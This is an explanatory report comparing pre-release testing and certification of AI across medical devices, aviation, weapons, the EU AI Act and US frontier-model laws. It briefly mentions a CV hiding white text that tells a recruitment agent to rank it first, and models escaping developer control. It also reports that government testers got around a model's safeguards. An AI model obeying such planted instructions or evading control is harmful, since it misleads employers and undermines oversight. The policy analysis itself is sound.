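An update to medical software may change what the regulator reviewed. The FDA normally requires a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This discourages dangerous changes but can also delay useful ones. For example, a developer who has found a way to miss fewer cases of a disease may have to leave the older version in clinics for months.

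Congress created an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The developer submits the plan together with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the developer can later make the listed changes without another submission. The FDA's guidance, first finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts:

- A description of the changes the developer intends to make.
- A protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the pass marks and how users will find out.
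- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the developer will control the risks.

For example, the maker of an eye-screening system might plan to support a new camera. The protocol could require the updated software to at least match the original's sensitivity and specificity on photographs from several hundred new patients. Under the plan, the developer can release the update only if it passes. Adding a test for another eye disease would change the system's intended use, so the developer would need to make a new submission.

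Under such a plan, the regulator approves the test and the pass mark, and the developer later judges the result, which is a limited form of self-certification. It should work best for narrow changes with clear measurements, such as a new camera. The FDA would know much less about what it was approving if the plan were to "improve the model with more data."

EU law contains a similar idea. Under both the machinery rules and the AI Act, a change counts as a substantial modification only if, among other conditions, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. A manufacturer cannot avoid assessment under either law by listing every imaginable change, because the first assessment has to cover the planned changes.

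### Aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer must get a type certificate for each design from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. Despite its name, the certificate is an authorisation from a public authority. The manufacturer's engineers do much of the detailed checking on the authority's behalf, an arrangement that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

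Testing alone cannot show that an airliner is safe enough. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which regulators usually interpret as about once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly that many hours. Aviation therefore relies heavily on design assurance, which means showing that engineers developed each part carefully enough for the harm its failure could cause.

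Engineers first assign each software function a level based on the consequences of failure, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The main standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and to the tests that check it. They also look for code that doesn't correspond to any requirement, because it might do something unexpected.

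At level A, tests must also show that every condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. Suppose software may deploy the brakes only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has landed intentionally. Testers would vary each condition while holding the other constant. If changing one condition never changed the outcome, they would have found a mistake.

Learned components fit this process badly. For example, the code of a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image consists largely of multiplications and additions, and a single image may run every line. Engineers could then achieve complete coverage without learning whether the network recognises a runway in fog. They also cannot trace the requirement "detect the runway" to particular lines, because the network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers learned from training data.

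Autonomy itself is less of an obstacle to certification than machine learning. In 2020 the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland, which can choose an airport and land a small aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated. It uses conventional software, so engineers could apply established methods. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates systems that have finished learning before release from those that continue to learn in service. Systems that keep learning are much harder to certify, for the same reason that Germany's ethics commission was wary of self-learning cars. The Machinery Regulation would be clearer if it made the same distinction.

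EASA proposed detailed rules on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and invited comments until February 2026. Its approach adds learning assurance to ordinary design assurance. For the runway detector, the developer would specify the operational design domain, meaning the conditions the detector is designed for, such as certain runway types, light levels and weather. The developer would then show that the training and test images represent those conditions, keep the two sets apart, and measure how well the network handles images not used in training. Finally, the developer would check that the network behaves the same on the aircraft's computer as it did during training.

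The proposal also covers whether pilots can understand what the system is doing, and how to reduce the risk that remains. One way to do this is to have conventional software compare the detected runway with satellite navigation and reject implausible answers. Engineers can certify this simple check by established methods, so less depends on the network. The check works only if there is a second source of information that does not fail for the same reason as the network.

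The proposal builds on earlier EASA guidance that was limited to AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It is unlikely to lead directly to an airliner flown by a neural network with no pilot. The proposal fits with the AI Act. According to the Council of the European Union, aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account without interfering with aviation's existing assessment procedures. Aircraft makers will therefore not need a separate AI certificate.

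Small drones follow a different system. In the EU, permission to fly depends on where and how the drone will be used as well as on its design. Operators can fly low-risk drones without prior authorisation, but autonomous flight is not allowed in that category. For riskier flights, the operator assesses the dangers to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the national authority decides whether to authorise the operation.

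### Weapons

No outside body certifies autonomous weapons. A state that buys an autonomous missile tests it, reviews its legality and decides whether to use it, and the people the missile is most likely to harm have no part in that process.

The main international duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. When a state that has joined the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for instance, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. The United States has not joined the protocol but carries out legal reviews under its own policy.

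Lawyers can hardly review an autonomous weapon under Article 36 without test results, though the article does not mention testing. They can judge an ordinary shell largely from its blast and accuracy. An autonomous drone's ability to tell a military lorry from a school bus depends on its software, and may change with smoke, snow or an enemy's camouflage. If the drone was tested only on lorries in a desert, lawyers have little basis for approving its use in a city. Lawyers can also approve a weapon with restrictions, such as using it only at sea.

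States do not have to publish or share their reviews, so outsiders can rarely judge whether they are thorough. It is also unclear when a software update makes a weapon new enough to need another review. This matters more as armies update their drones more often. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) takes it as well known from Ukraine that battlefield technology outpaces militaries. A six-month review is of limited use if the software changes every week, but skipping it would defeat the purpose of Article 36.

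The United States has more specific testing rules in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not require a person to approve each shot.

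The directive requires developers to verify the hardware and software, and to test the weapon under realistic conditions. The results must give enough confidence that the weapon will:

- Work as expected against opponents who adapt and try to counter it.
- Attack only within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask for further instructions.
- Be robust enough to keep failures, and the damage they do, to a minimum.

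Testers therefore have to imitate enemy tactics as well as measure accuracy. They might jam a drone's navigation, place decoys beside its target or cut its radio link just before it attacks. After a change to the software, they must check that the safety features still work. But the directive sets no maximum rate of mistaken attacks, so senior officials decide how much confidence is enough.

Senior Pentagon officials generally review an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and before the military fields it. Some systems are exempt, including certain defences against incoming missiles that operators supervise. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. A separate Pentagon office oversees operational testing and reports to Congress, which makes it somewhat independent of the people who want the weapon. In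 May 2025 the defence secretary cut that office's staff by about half.

Some of the most important military AI may not count as a weapon. In June 2026 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched Agent Network. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), it uses AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing, but a system that only offers options probably falls outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. If a tired commander accepts every option, the system could still have much the same influence over who is attacked as an autonomous weapon would.

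Richard and colleagues examined whether existing methods could support such a promise. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight assumptions behind them, and concluded that agents weaken all eight. One is that the system in the field is the same as the one tested. But an agent that remembers earlier work may behave differently a week later without any update, and it may pass tasks to other agents that did not exist during the tests. Even accurate test results may therefore be of little use in predicting what the system will do in a war.

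They think narrower claims are still possible if the methods mature. Testers might show that an agent works within one limited mission and that fixed software blocks certain actions, and they might measure how much the agent's answers vary when it repeats a task. They also propose that test evidence should expire under stated conditions, and that a named person should be responsible for what remains uncertain. The institution using the system would then have to keep deciding whether to use it. It could easily neglect this during a war, especially since it would set the expiry conditions, check them and want to keep using the system.

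The American rules were under discussion throughout the summer of 2026. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported in June that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported that a Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Committee approval alone does not make them law. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the Pentagon's definitions and warned that people could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Testing depends on that definition, because a developer whose product falls outside it can avoid the senior review.

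### Who permits release

| Field | What is tested or examined | Who judges the result | What permits release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in the EU | Hazards, contact forces, stopping and control systems | Usually the manufacturer; a notified body for self-evolving safety functions | The manufacturer's declaration of conformity, with a certificate where required |
| Medical AI in the United States | Accuracy, software and use by intended staff | The FDA; the developer for updates under an approved plan | FDA clearance, De Novo classification or premarket approval |
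| Medical AI in the EU | Clinical evidence, software and quality management | Usually a notified body | A certificate and the manufacturer's declaration |
| Aircraft | Design process, software, parts and flight behaviour | EASA, the FAA or another aviation authority | A type certificate for the design |
| Autonomous weapons in the United States | Reliability, limits on attacks and resistance to countermeasures | Military testers, lawyers and senior officials | Internal approval after legal and senior review, unless an exemption or waiver applies |

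## What does general AI law require to be tested, and who checks it?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers AI in many fields, but it requires developers to test only the systems it classes as high-risk. Developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems may judge the results themselves. None of these duties apply yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

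Two imaginary systems show how the procedure works. One is a recruitment agent, a program that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and books interviews. The other is insulin pump software that reads a patient's blood sugar and decides how much insulin to deliver.

### Which systems are high-risk

The recruitment agent is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists software for choosing job applicants. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

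The pump's software is high-risk because of the product it belongs to. AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside assessment of the product. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone. The definition clearly covers the pump's dosing software, but probably not a program that arranges its menus.

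Classification depends heavily on the purpose the developer declares. A general chatbot is not on the list, so these rules do not require its developer to test it, even if lonely users come to depend on it. If a company sells the same chatbot for ranking job applicants, the chatbot becomes high-risk. The Act's duties for general-purpose models are separate.

Developers can also conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts applications by date might qualify, but one that profiles applicants cannot. The developer must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the law firm Cooley reports that Parliament and the Council refused. Without registration, outsiders would have little chance of noticing that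 a developer had wrongly exempted itself.

### From a list of risks to a pass mark

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then estimate how serious these are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. They must reduce each risk by design where they can, add safeguards where they cannot, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable people.

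The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 does not specify who judges it. The article covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or information. The maker of the recruitment agent would have to consider whether it unfairly rejects older applicants, but probably not whether cheap automated screening will change the labour market.

Developers must finish testing before release and must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A metric is whatever the developer measures, and a probabilistic threshold is a pass mark stated as a rate or likelihood. For the pump, the metric might be how often it delivers a dangerously large dose, and the threshold might be fewer than one such dose in a million. For the recruitment agent, the developer might measure how often it rejects people whom experienced recruiters would have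 interviewed, and set a maximum difference in that rate between men and women.

Setting the pass mark before testing stops a developer from choosing one to fit the results, but the developer can still choose an easy mark. The Act contains no figures, and *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a study of 37 British and EU policy documents, found that the Act leaves important choices about measures and thresholds to developers.

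Yorke also ran an experiment showing how much those choices can matter. Eight setups of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sorted 1,200 questions from the British Parliament into 21 topics. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 percent, but 24.3 percent of the questions received different labels depending on the setup. When Yorke counted only the questions on which all eight setups agreed, the main setup's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 percent, even though its answers were the same.

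Sorting parliamentary questions differs from recruitment, and newer models may be more consistent. But if the recruitment agent behaved similarly, changing a setting could alter the result for one applicant in four, and its developer could still truthfully report stable accuracy. Article 9 requires consistent performance but does not prescribe how to measure consistency.

*Article 15*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, so the pump's developer might feed it an impossible sugar reading and check that it stops delivering insulin. Cybersecurity includes resisting attacks specific to AI. For example, an applicant could hide white text in a CV telling the agent to rank it first, and the developer should test whether this works.

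The EU Artificial Intelligence Act again gives no number for "appropriate". The European Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. The instructions for use must at least state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it, so an employer can compare two agents if their developers use the same metric.

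A recent prohibition makes some testing necessary even for systems that are not high-risk. Since 2 December 2026, developers may not release AI that foreseeably and reproducibly generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has adequate safeguards. The Act does not prescribe a test for this, but developers can hardly know whether their safeguards work without trying to get around them.

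### Trials on applicants and patients

Developers may also test high-risk systems in real conditions before release. The Act's original text allowed this only for systems on the Annex III list, and the Omnibus extended it to AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. Other laws on trials, including those for medical devices, still apply.

The developer must send a trial plan to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the trial counts as approved if the authority has not answered within 30 days, except in countries whose law does not recognise approval by silence. A trial could therefore start without any official reading the plan. The trial may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by six more.

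Participants must give informed consent before the trial. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* requires the developer to explain the trial's purpose, its length and any inconvenience. Participants may leave at any time without giving a reason, and the developer must tell them how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed or disregarded. The police may run a trial without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the trial must not have any negative effect on participants, and the police must delete participants' data afterwards.

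These safeguards suit the insulin pump well, since patients are used to being asked about trials. They suit the recruitment agent less well because an applicant who badly wants the job may agree to take part for fear that refusing might look uncooperative, even though the law forbids disadvantaging anyone who refuses.

The Omnibus also allows member states to permit similar trials of cars, aircraft and machinery, which are otherwise covered by separate laws. The developer and the authority must agree on a plan, and the test subjects must consent. The Act defines a subject as someone who "participates" in the trial, and it is unclear whether this includes a pedestrian who crosses in front of a test car. If it does, the trial is practically impossible because every such pedestrian would have to consent, a problem the European Parliament's consent clause of 2017 also had. If pedestrians are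 not included, some of the people in most danger have no say in the trial.

### Who decides whether a system passes

The recruitment agent's developer decides for itself whether the agent meets the Act's requirements, because the European Commission's *Article 43* assigns every listed system outside biometrics to a procedure called internal control. Under this procedure, described in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the developer verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks that it developed the system as the documents describe.

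Internal control also applies to AI that helps run power grids and water supplies, where one failure could affect a whole city. The Commission may later require outside assessment by notified bodies in these areas. It would have to consider how well internal control has worked and whether those bodies have enough capacity.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces or emotions. Their developers may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system.

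The insulin pump falls under medical device law, which requires a notified body to examine it. That examination also covers the AI requirements, so the manufacturer does not need a second procedure. The notified body can ask for more tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the manufacturer's do not satisfy it. No outside body can demand more tests of the recruitment agent, or run its own, before release.

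| System | Who assesses it before release | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed systems outside biometrics, such as recruitment and credit | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for the police, immigration or asylum services | 2 December 2027 |
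| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Some product laws let manufacturers skip the notified body if they follow harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that adding high-risk AI does not remove this option, but to use it, the manufacturer must also follow standards that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system.

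Once a system has passed, its developer signs an EU declaration of conformity, accepting responsibility for it, and adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software. Most stand-alone systems also go into the EU database. The recruitment agent and the pump both carry the CE marking, but only the pump's is followed by a notified body's identification number. An employer who doesn't know about the number could easily assume that someone independent had tested the agent.

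### Late standards, late deadlines

As with other products, following a harmonised standard gives a developer a presumption of conformity. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for AI. The main drafts deal with:

- quality management
- risk management
- record-keeping, transparency and human oversight
- accuracy and robustness
- cybersecurity
- data quality
- bias

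According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), only the draft standard on quality management had completed public consultation by early 2026. The others were still confidential working drafts. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026, and planned to speed up six of the most delayed drafts by publishing them directly after a successful consultation vote.

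The lawmakers' main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules included late standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. The rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in products. The European Commission wanted them to start six or twelve months after it had confirmed that the standards were ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan for a fixed date, but they will have to comply without the standards if those are delayed again.

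The developer of a biometric system, such as emotion recognition software, must have it checked by an outside notified body as long as there are no harmonised standards or substitute specifications. Once the standards exist, the developer can follow them and do its own assessment. Self-assessment makes sense if a standard is so precise that anyone applying it would reach the same answer, as with a limit on the force of a robot arm, but much less sense if the standard lets the developer choose its own pass mark.

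The notified bodies are not ready either. The Omnibus therefore lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, if the authorities have checked certain aspects of their competence and independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028, about six months before the rules for products begin. A new list of codes limits each body to the kinds of AI it understands, such as systems that process images or text. AI agents come under a code for "other emerging AI technologies", which suggests that lawmakers were not sure what expertise was needed to assess them.

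Systems already on sale when the rules start can largely avoid them. If the recruitment agent's developer sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model indefinitely without a conformity assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. An agent meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives developers a reason to release systems early and then avoid significant redesigns, even those that would make the systems safer. Software that changes every few months may soon lose the exemption.

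### A self-certified emotion recogniser

Autischer and colleagues certified their own emotion recognition program against the Fraunhofer catalogue, and their study shows what a careful self-assessment can find. The program, which sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, came from RIOT, an art installation that records a viewer's face with a webcam and changes the plot of a film according to the viewer's emotions.

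The first version of the program was right 54 percent of the time, about twice as often as guessing. An earlier assessment, based mainly on documents, had recorded its accuracy but did not reveal that the program hardly distinguished between the emotions, even when it picked the right one. On average, it gave its chosen emotion a probability of only about 27 percent, while an even split between the four emotions would give 25 percent. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread its probabilities, was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is 1.39.

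The researchers enlarged the model, added more varied pictures and labelled the faces by gender, race and age so that they could compare groups.

| Measure | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9 percent | 68.2 percent |
| Average confidence | 27 percent | 78.7 percent |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy gap between men and women | Not measured | 3.6 percentage points |
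| Largest gap between racial groups | Not measured | 7.9 percentage points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not measured | 45.6 percent |

The improved program passed its minimum of 60 percent accuracy, and the researchers accepted the gaps in its results between men and women and between racial groups. They did not fix its poor results for people over 70, because they found no more training pictures and older people were not the installation's main audience. They acknowledged that this problem would have to be solved before the program could be certified for other uses.

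These decisions are reasonable for an art installation, but the same people built the program, chose the limits and decided which failures to excuse. An outside assessor might have objected to some of their decisions. For example, they counted the rise in the program's confidence as a gain in reliability, but the program went from underconfident to overconfident. Its average confidence is now about 79 percent, and it is right only 68 percent of the time.

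This result did not amount to legal conformity, partly because the official standards were missing. The researchers had also not set up the quality management and post-market monitoring that the Act requires, or carried out its formal assessment procedure. Under Article 43, they could not have completed that procedure alone, because an emotion recognition system needs a notified body when there are no harmonised standards. The Act has also banned most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, however well it performs.

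### When an update needs a new assessment

A high-risk system must go through conformity assessment again after a substantial modification, meaning an unforeseen change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. This applies even if the developer sells no further copies and the existing customer keeps using the system.

If the recruitment agent's developer corrects the spelling in its emails to applicants, nothing relevant to the assessment changes. If the developer replaces the language model that ranks the applicants, the accuracy and bias results may no longer hold, so the agent probably needs a new assessment unless the developer planned and documented the replacement from the start. Selling the agent to universities for choosing students would change its purpose. Systems that continue learning after release may change without a new assessment, but only in ways that the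 developer determined and documented in advance.

The recruitment agent's developer would decide whether a change was substantial and, if so, carry out the new assessment itself. Self-assessment is cheap, so it should not discourage improvements, but a developer in a hurry has a reason to classify a substantial change as minor to avoid reassessment.

AI agents make the rule harder to apply because their behaviour can shift without an update. The recruitment agent might remember which applicants an employer hired and gradually favour similar people, without anyone modifying it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A developer could reduce the problem by limiting what the agent remembers and regularly repeating the original tests.

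If a recruitment firm turns another company's general office assistant into a tool for ranking applicants, the firm takes over the developer's legal duties, including the assessment. The Omnibus obliges the original developer to help with documentation, information about known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Without that help, the firm might have to test a system it hardly understands.

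### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has put a similar idea into an international treaty, the Framework Convention on AI. Article 16 obliges states to manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Their measures must require testing, "where appropriate", before a system's first use and when someone significantly modifies it.

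The convention does not list high-risk systems, require metrics or specify who checks the results. It excludes national defence and lets each state choose how to deal with risks from private companies. A state could probably comply by requiring a short internal test of a few government systems.

The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it that day. It binds only states that ratify it, and it could enter into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. For EU countries, it adds little to the AI Act's testing rules. It would matter more in a country such as the United Kingdom, which has no general AI law that requires testing before release.

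## What must developers of frontier models and AI agents test?

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not cover a general chatbot, but since August 2025 another part of the Act has required developers to test the most powerful models that such chatbots run on. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These state laws mainly require developers to publish how they handle the most serious risks. None of the four laws requires official permission before release.

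A legislature can require a developer to run tests, publish what it tested, or let outsiders test, and it can impose any of these duties without the others. If the law only requires tests, a company could discover that its model helps amateurs hack banks and tell nobody. If the law only requires publication, the company could truthfully report that it ran two easy tests. If the law only requires the company to let outsiders test, they might find what the company missed, but the company could still release the model unless somebody has the power to stop it.

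### Europe's duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

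The article contains no list of tests and no pass mark. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies some of the detail. Companies that sign it promise to examine at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
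- harmful manipulation of people

For each risk, the company defines levels of capability and decides in advance which safeguards each level needs. One level might be that the model can guide a biology student through making a known toxin. The company tests whether the model has reached that level, and may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It therefore sets its own pass mark, as developers of high-risk systems do, but must justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company normally sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, though the public may see only a summary.

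Signatories also promise to have independent outsiders test the model. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is realistic because few organisations can do this work, but a company could exploit it by making little effort to find an evaluator.

Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A developer that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and prove its compliance another way.

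The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order a recall. Because developers don't need approval before releasing a model, the Commission will probably use these powers mostly on models that are already on the market.

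### California's duty to publish

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers a much narrower set of harms. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

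- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

An agent that emptied ten thousand pensioners' accounts through separate small frauds might fall outside this definition, because the losses would not come from a single incident.

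The Californian law applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful calculations a second would reach the European threshold in about 29 days and the Californian one in about 290. Its fuller duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

SB 53 requires testing only indirectly. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risks and how it uses third parties. It must then comply with that framework, so a developer that commits to very little testing has to do very little. But if a developer commits to having biologists test every new model, it breaks the law by not doing so.

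By the time of release, the developer must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, their results and how much third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can meet this last requirement by saying so. Smaller developers of frontier models only have to publish basic facts, such as which languages the model supports and what it is for.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets or security, but they must generally explain why and keep the full text for five years. No official can stop a release, but the attorney general can seek a civil penalty afterwards.

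An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement before the final vote, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds that the New York and California laws now have largely the same scope.

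New York's RAISE Act still differs from California's law in some ways. It adds an oversight office and, according to the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026), exempts universities engaged in academic research. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) treats the convergence between the two states as more important than such differences. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

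Illinois's law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, a requirement that the other two states dropped. The law met little opposition among legislators, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records a vote of 110 to 0 in the state's House of Representatives. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties concerning frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

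*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the auditors will check whether a company follows its own standards. An audit could therefore reveal that a developer promised three rounds of testing and ran one, but it might not reveal that the tests were too easy. This is still an improvement on California, where outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that it ran any tests.

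| Law | Risks covered | Evidence due by release | Outside review | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 and the Code of Practice | Systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation | An evaluation; signatories also report to the AI Office, normally by release | Promised in the Code, with exceptions | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
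| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control | A public summary of assessments | Optional, but the company must disclose its extent | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California | Nearly the same as California | Optional | None; amendments removed a ban on certain releases |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Nearly the same as California | A public summary of assessments | Annual audit from 2028 | None |

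### Is publication enough?

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A law that prescribed particular tests in 2023 might now require companies to give a computer-using agent a few hundred exam questions, which would not test how it operates a computer.

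*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes a similar case. Governments that act too early may lock in useless rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The companies, which have most of the expertise, design the tests and disclose the results, and public bodies check their claims. People who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the Californian office that receives the companies' reports, so the contributors know the system well, but some are not independent of it.

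So far, the laws rely more on trusting developers than on checking what they say. The same report concludes that California needs stronger organisations for evaluating models. The state can punish a false statement, but it may need access to the model or a whistleblower inside the company to recognise one. SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not give the state a general right to run its own tests. Private citizens cannot sue under any of the three laws. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only the attorneys general can enforce them.

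Others think the states have already gone too far. The R Street Institute, which favours limited government, put the RAISE Act on a list of ten kinds of bad state AI policy and warned of excessive paperwork and unclear reporting requirements. The paperwork is a modest burden for companies with over $500 million in revenue, especially since, according to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily.

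The definition of a frontier model is a more serious weakness. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. The number of calculations used in training is easy to measure, but it is a better indicator of the developer's spending than of the model's abilities. As methods improve, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state might then need another law.

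### Tests that depend on the company's consent

Britain has no law on frontier models, but in 2023 its government founded one of the best-known organisations for testing them, the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had tested over 30 models by April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). It also examines companies' safeguards and suggests improvements. Like AISI, its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies largely on agreements with developers.

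The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They examined its biological knowledge, its hacking and programming abilities, and its safeguards. In most cases, the American testers got around the safeguards they tried. The institutes had no say in whether the model was released, and Anthropic released it. That may have been sensible, since the model was much less capable than today's models and others had the same weakness.

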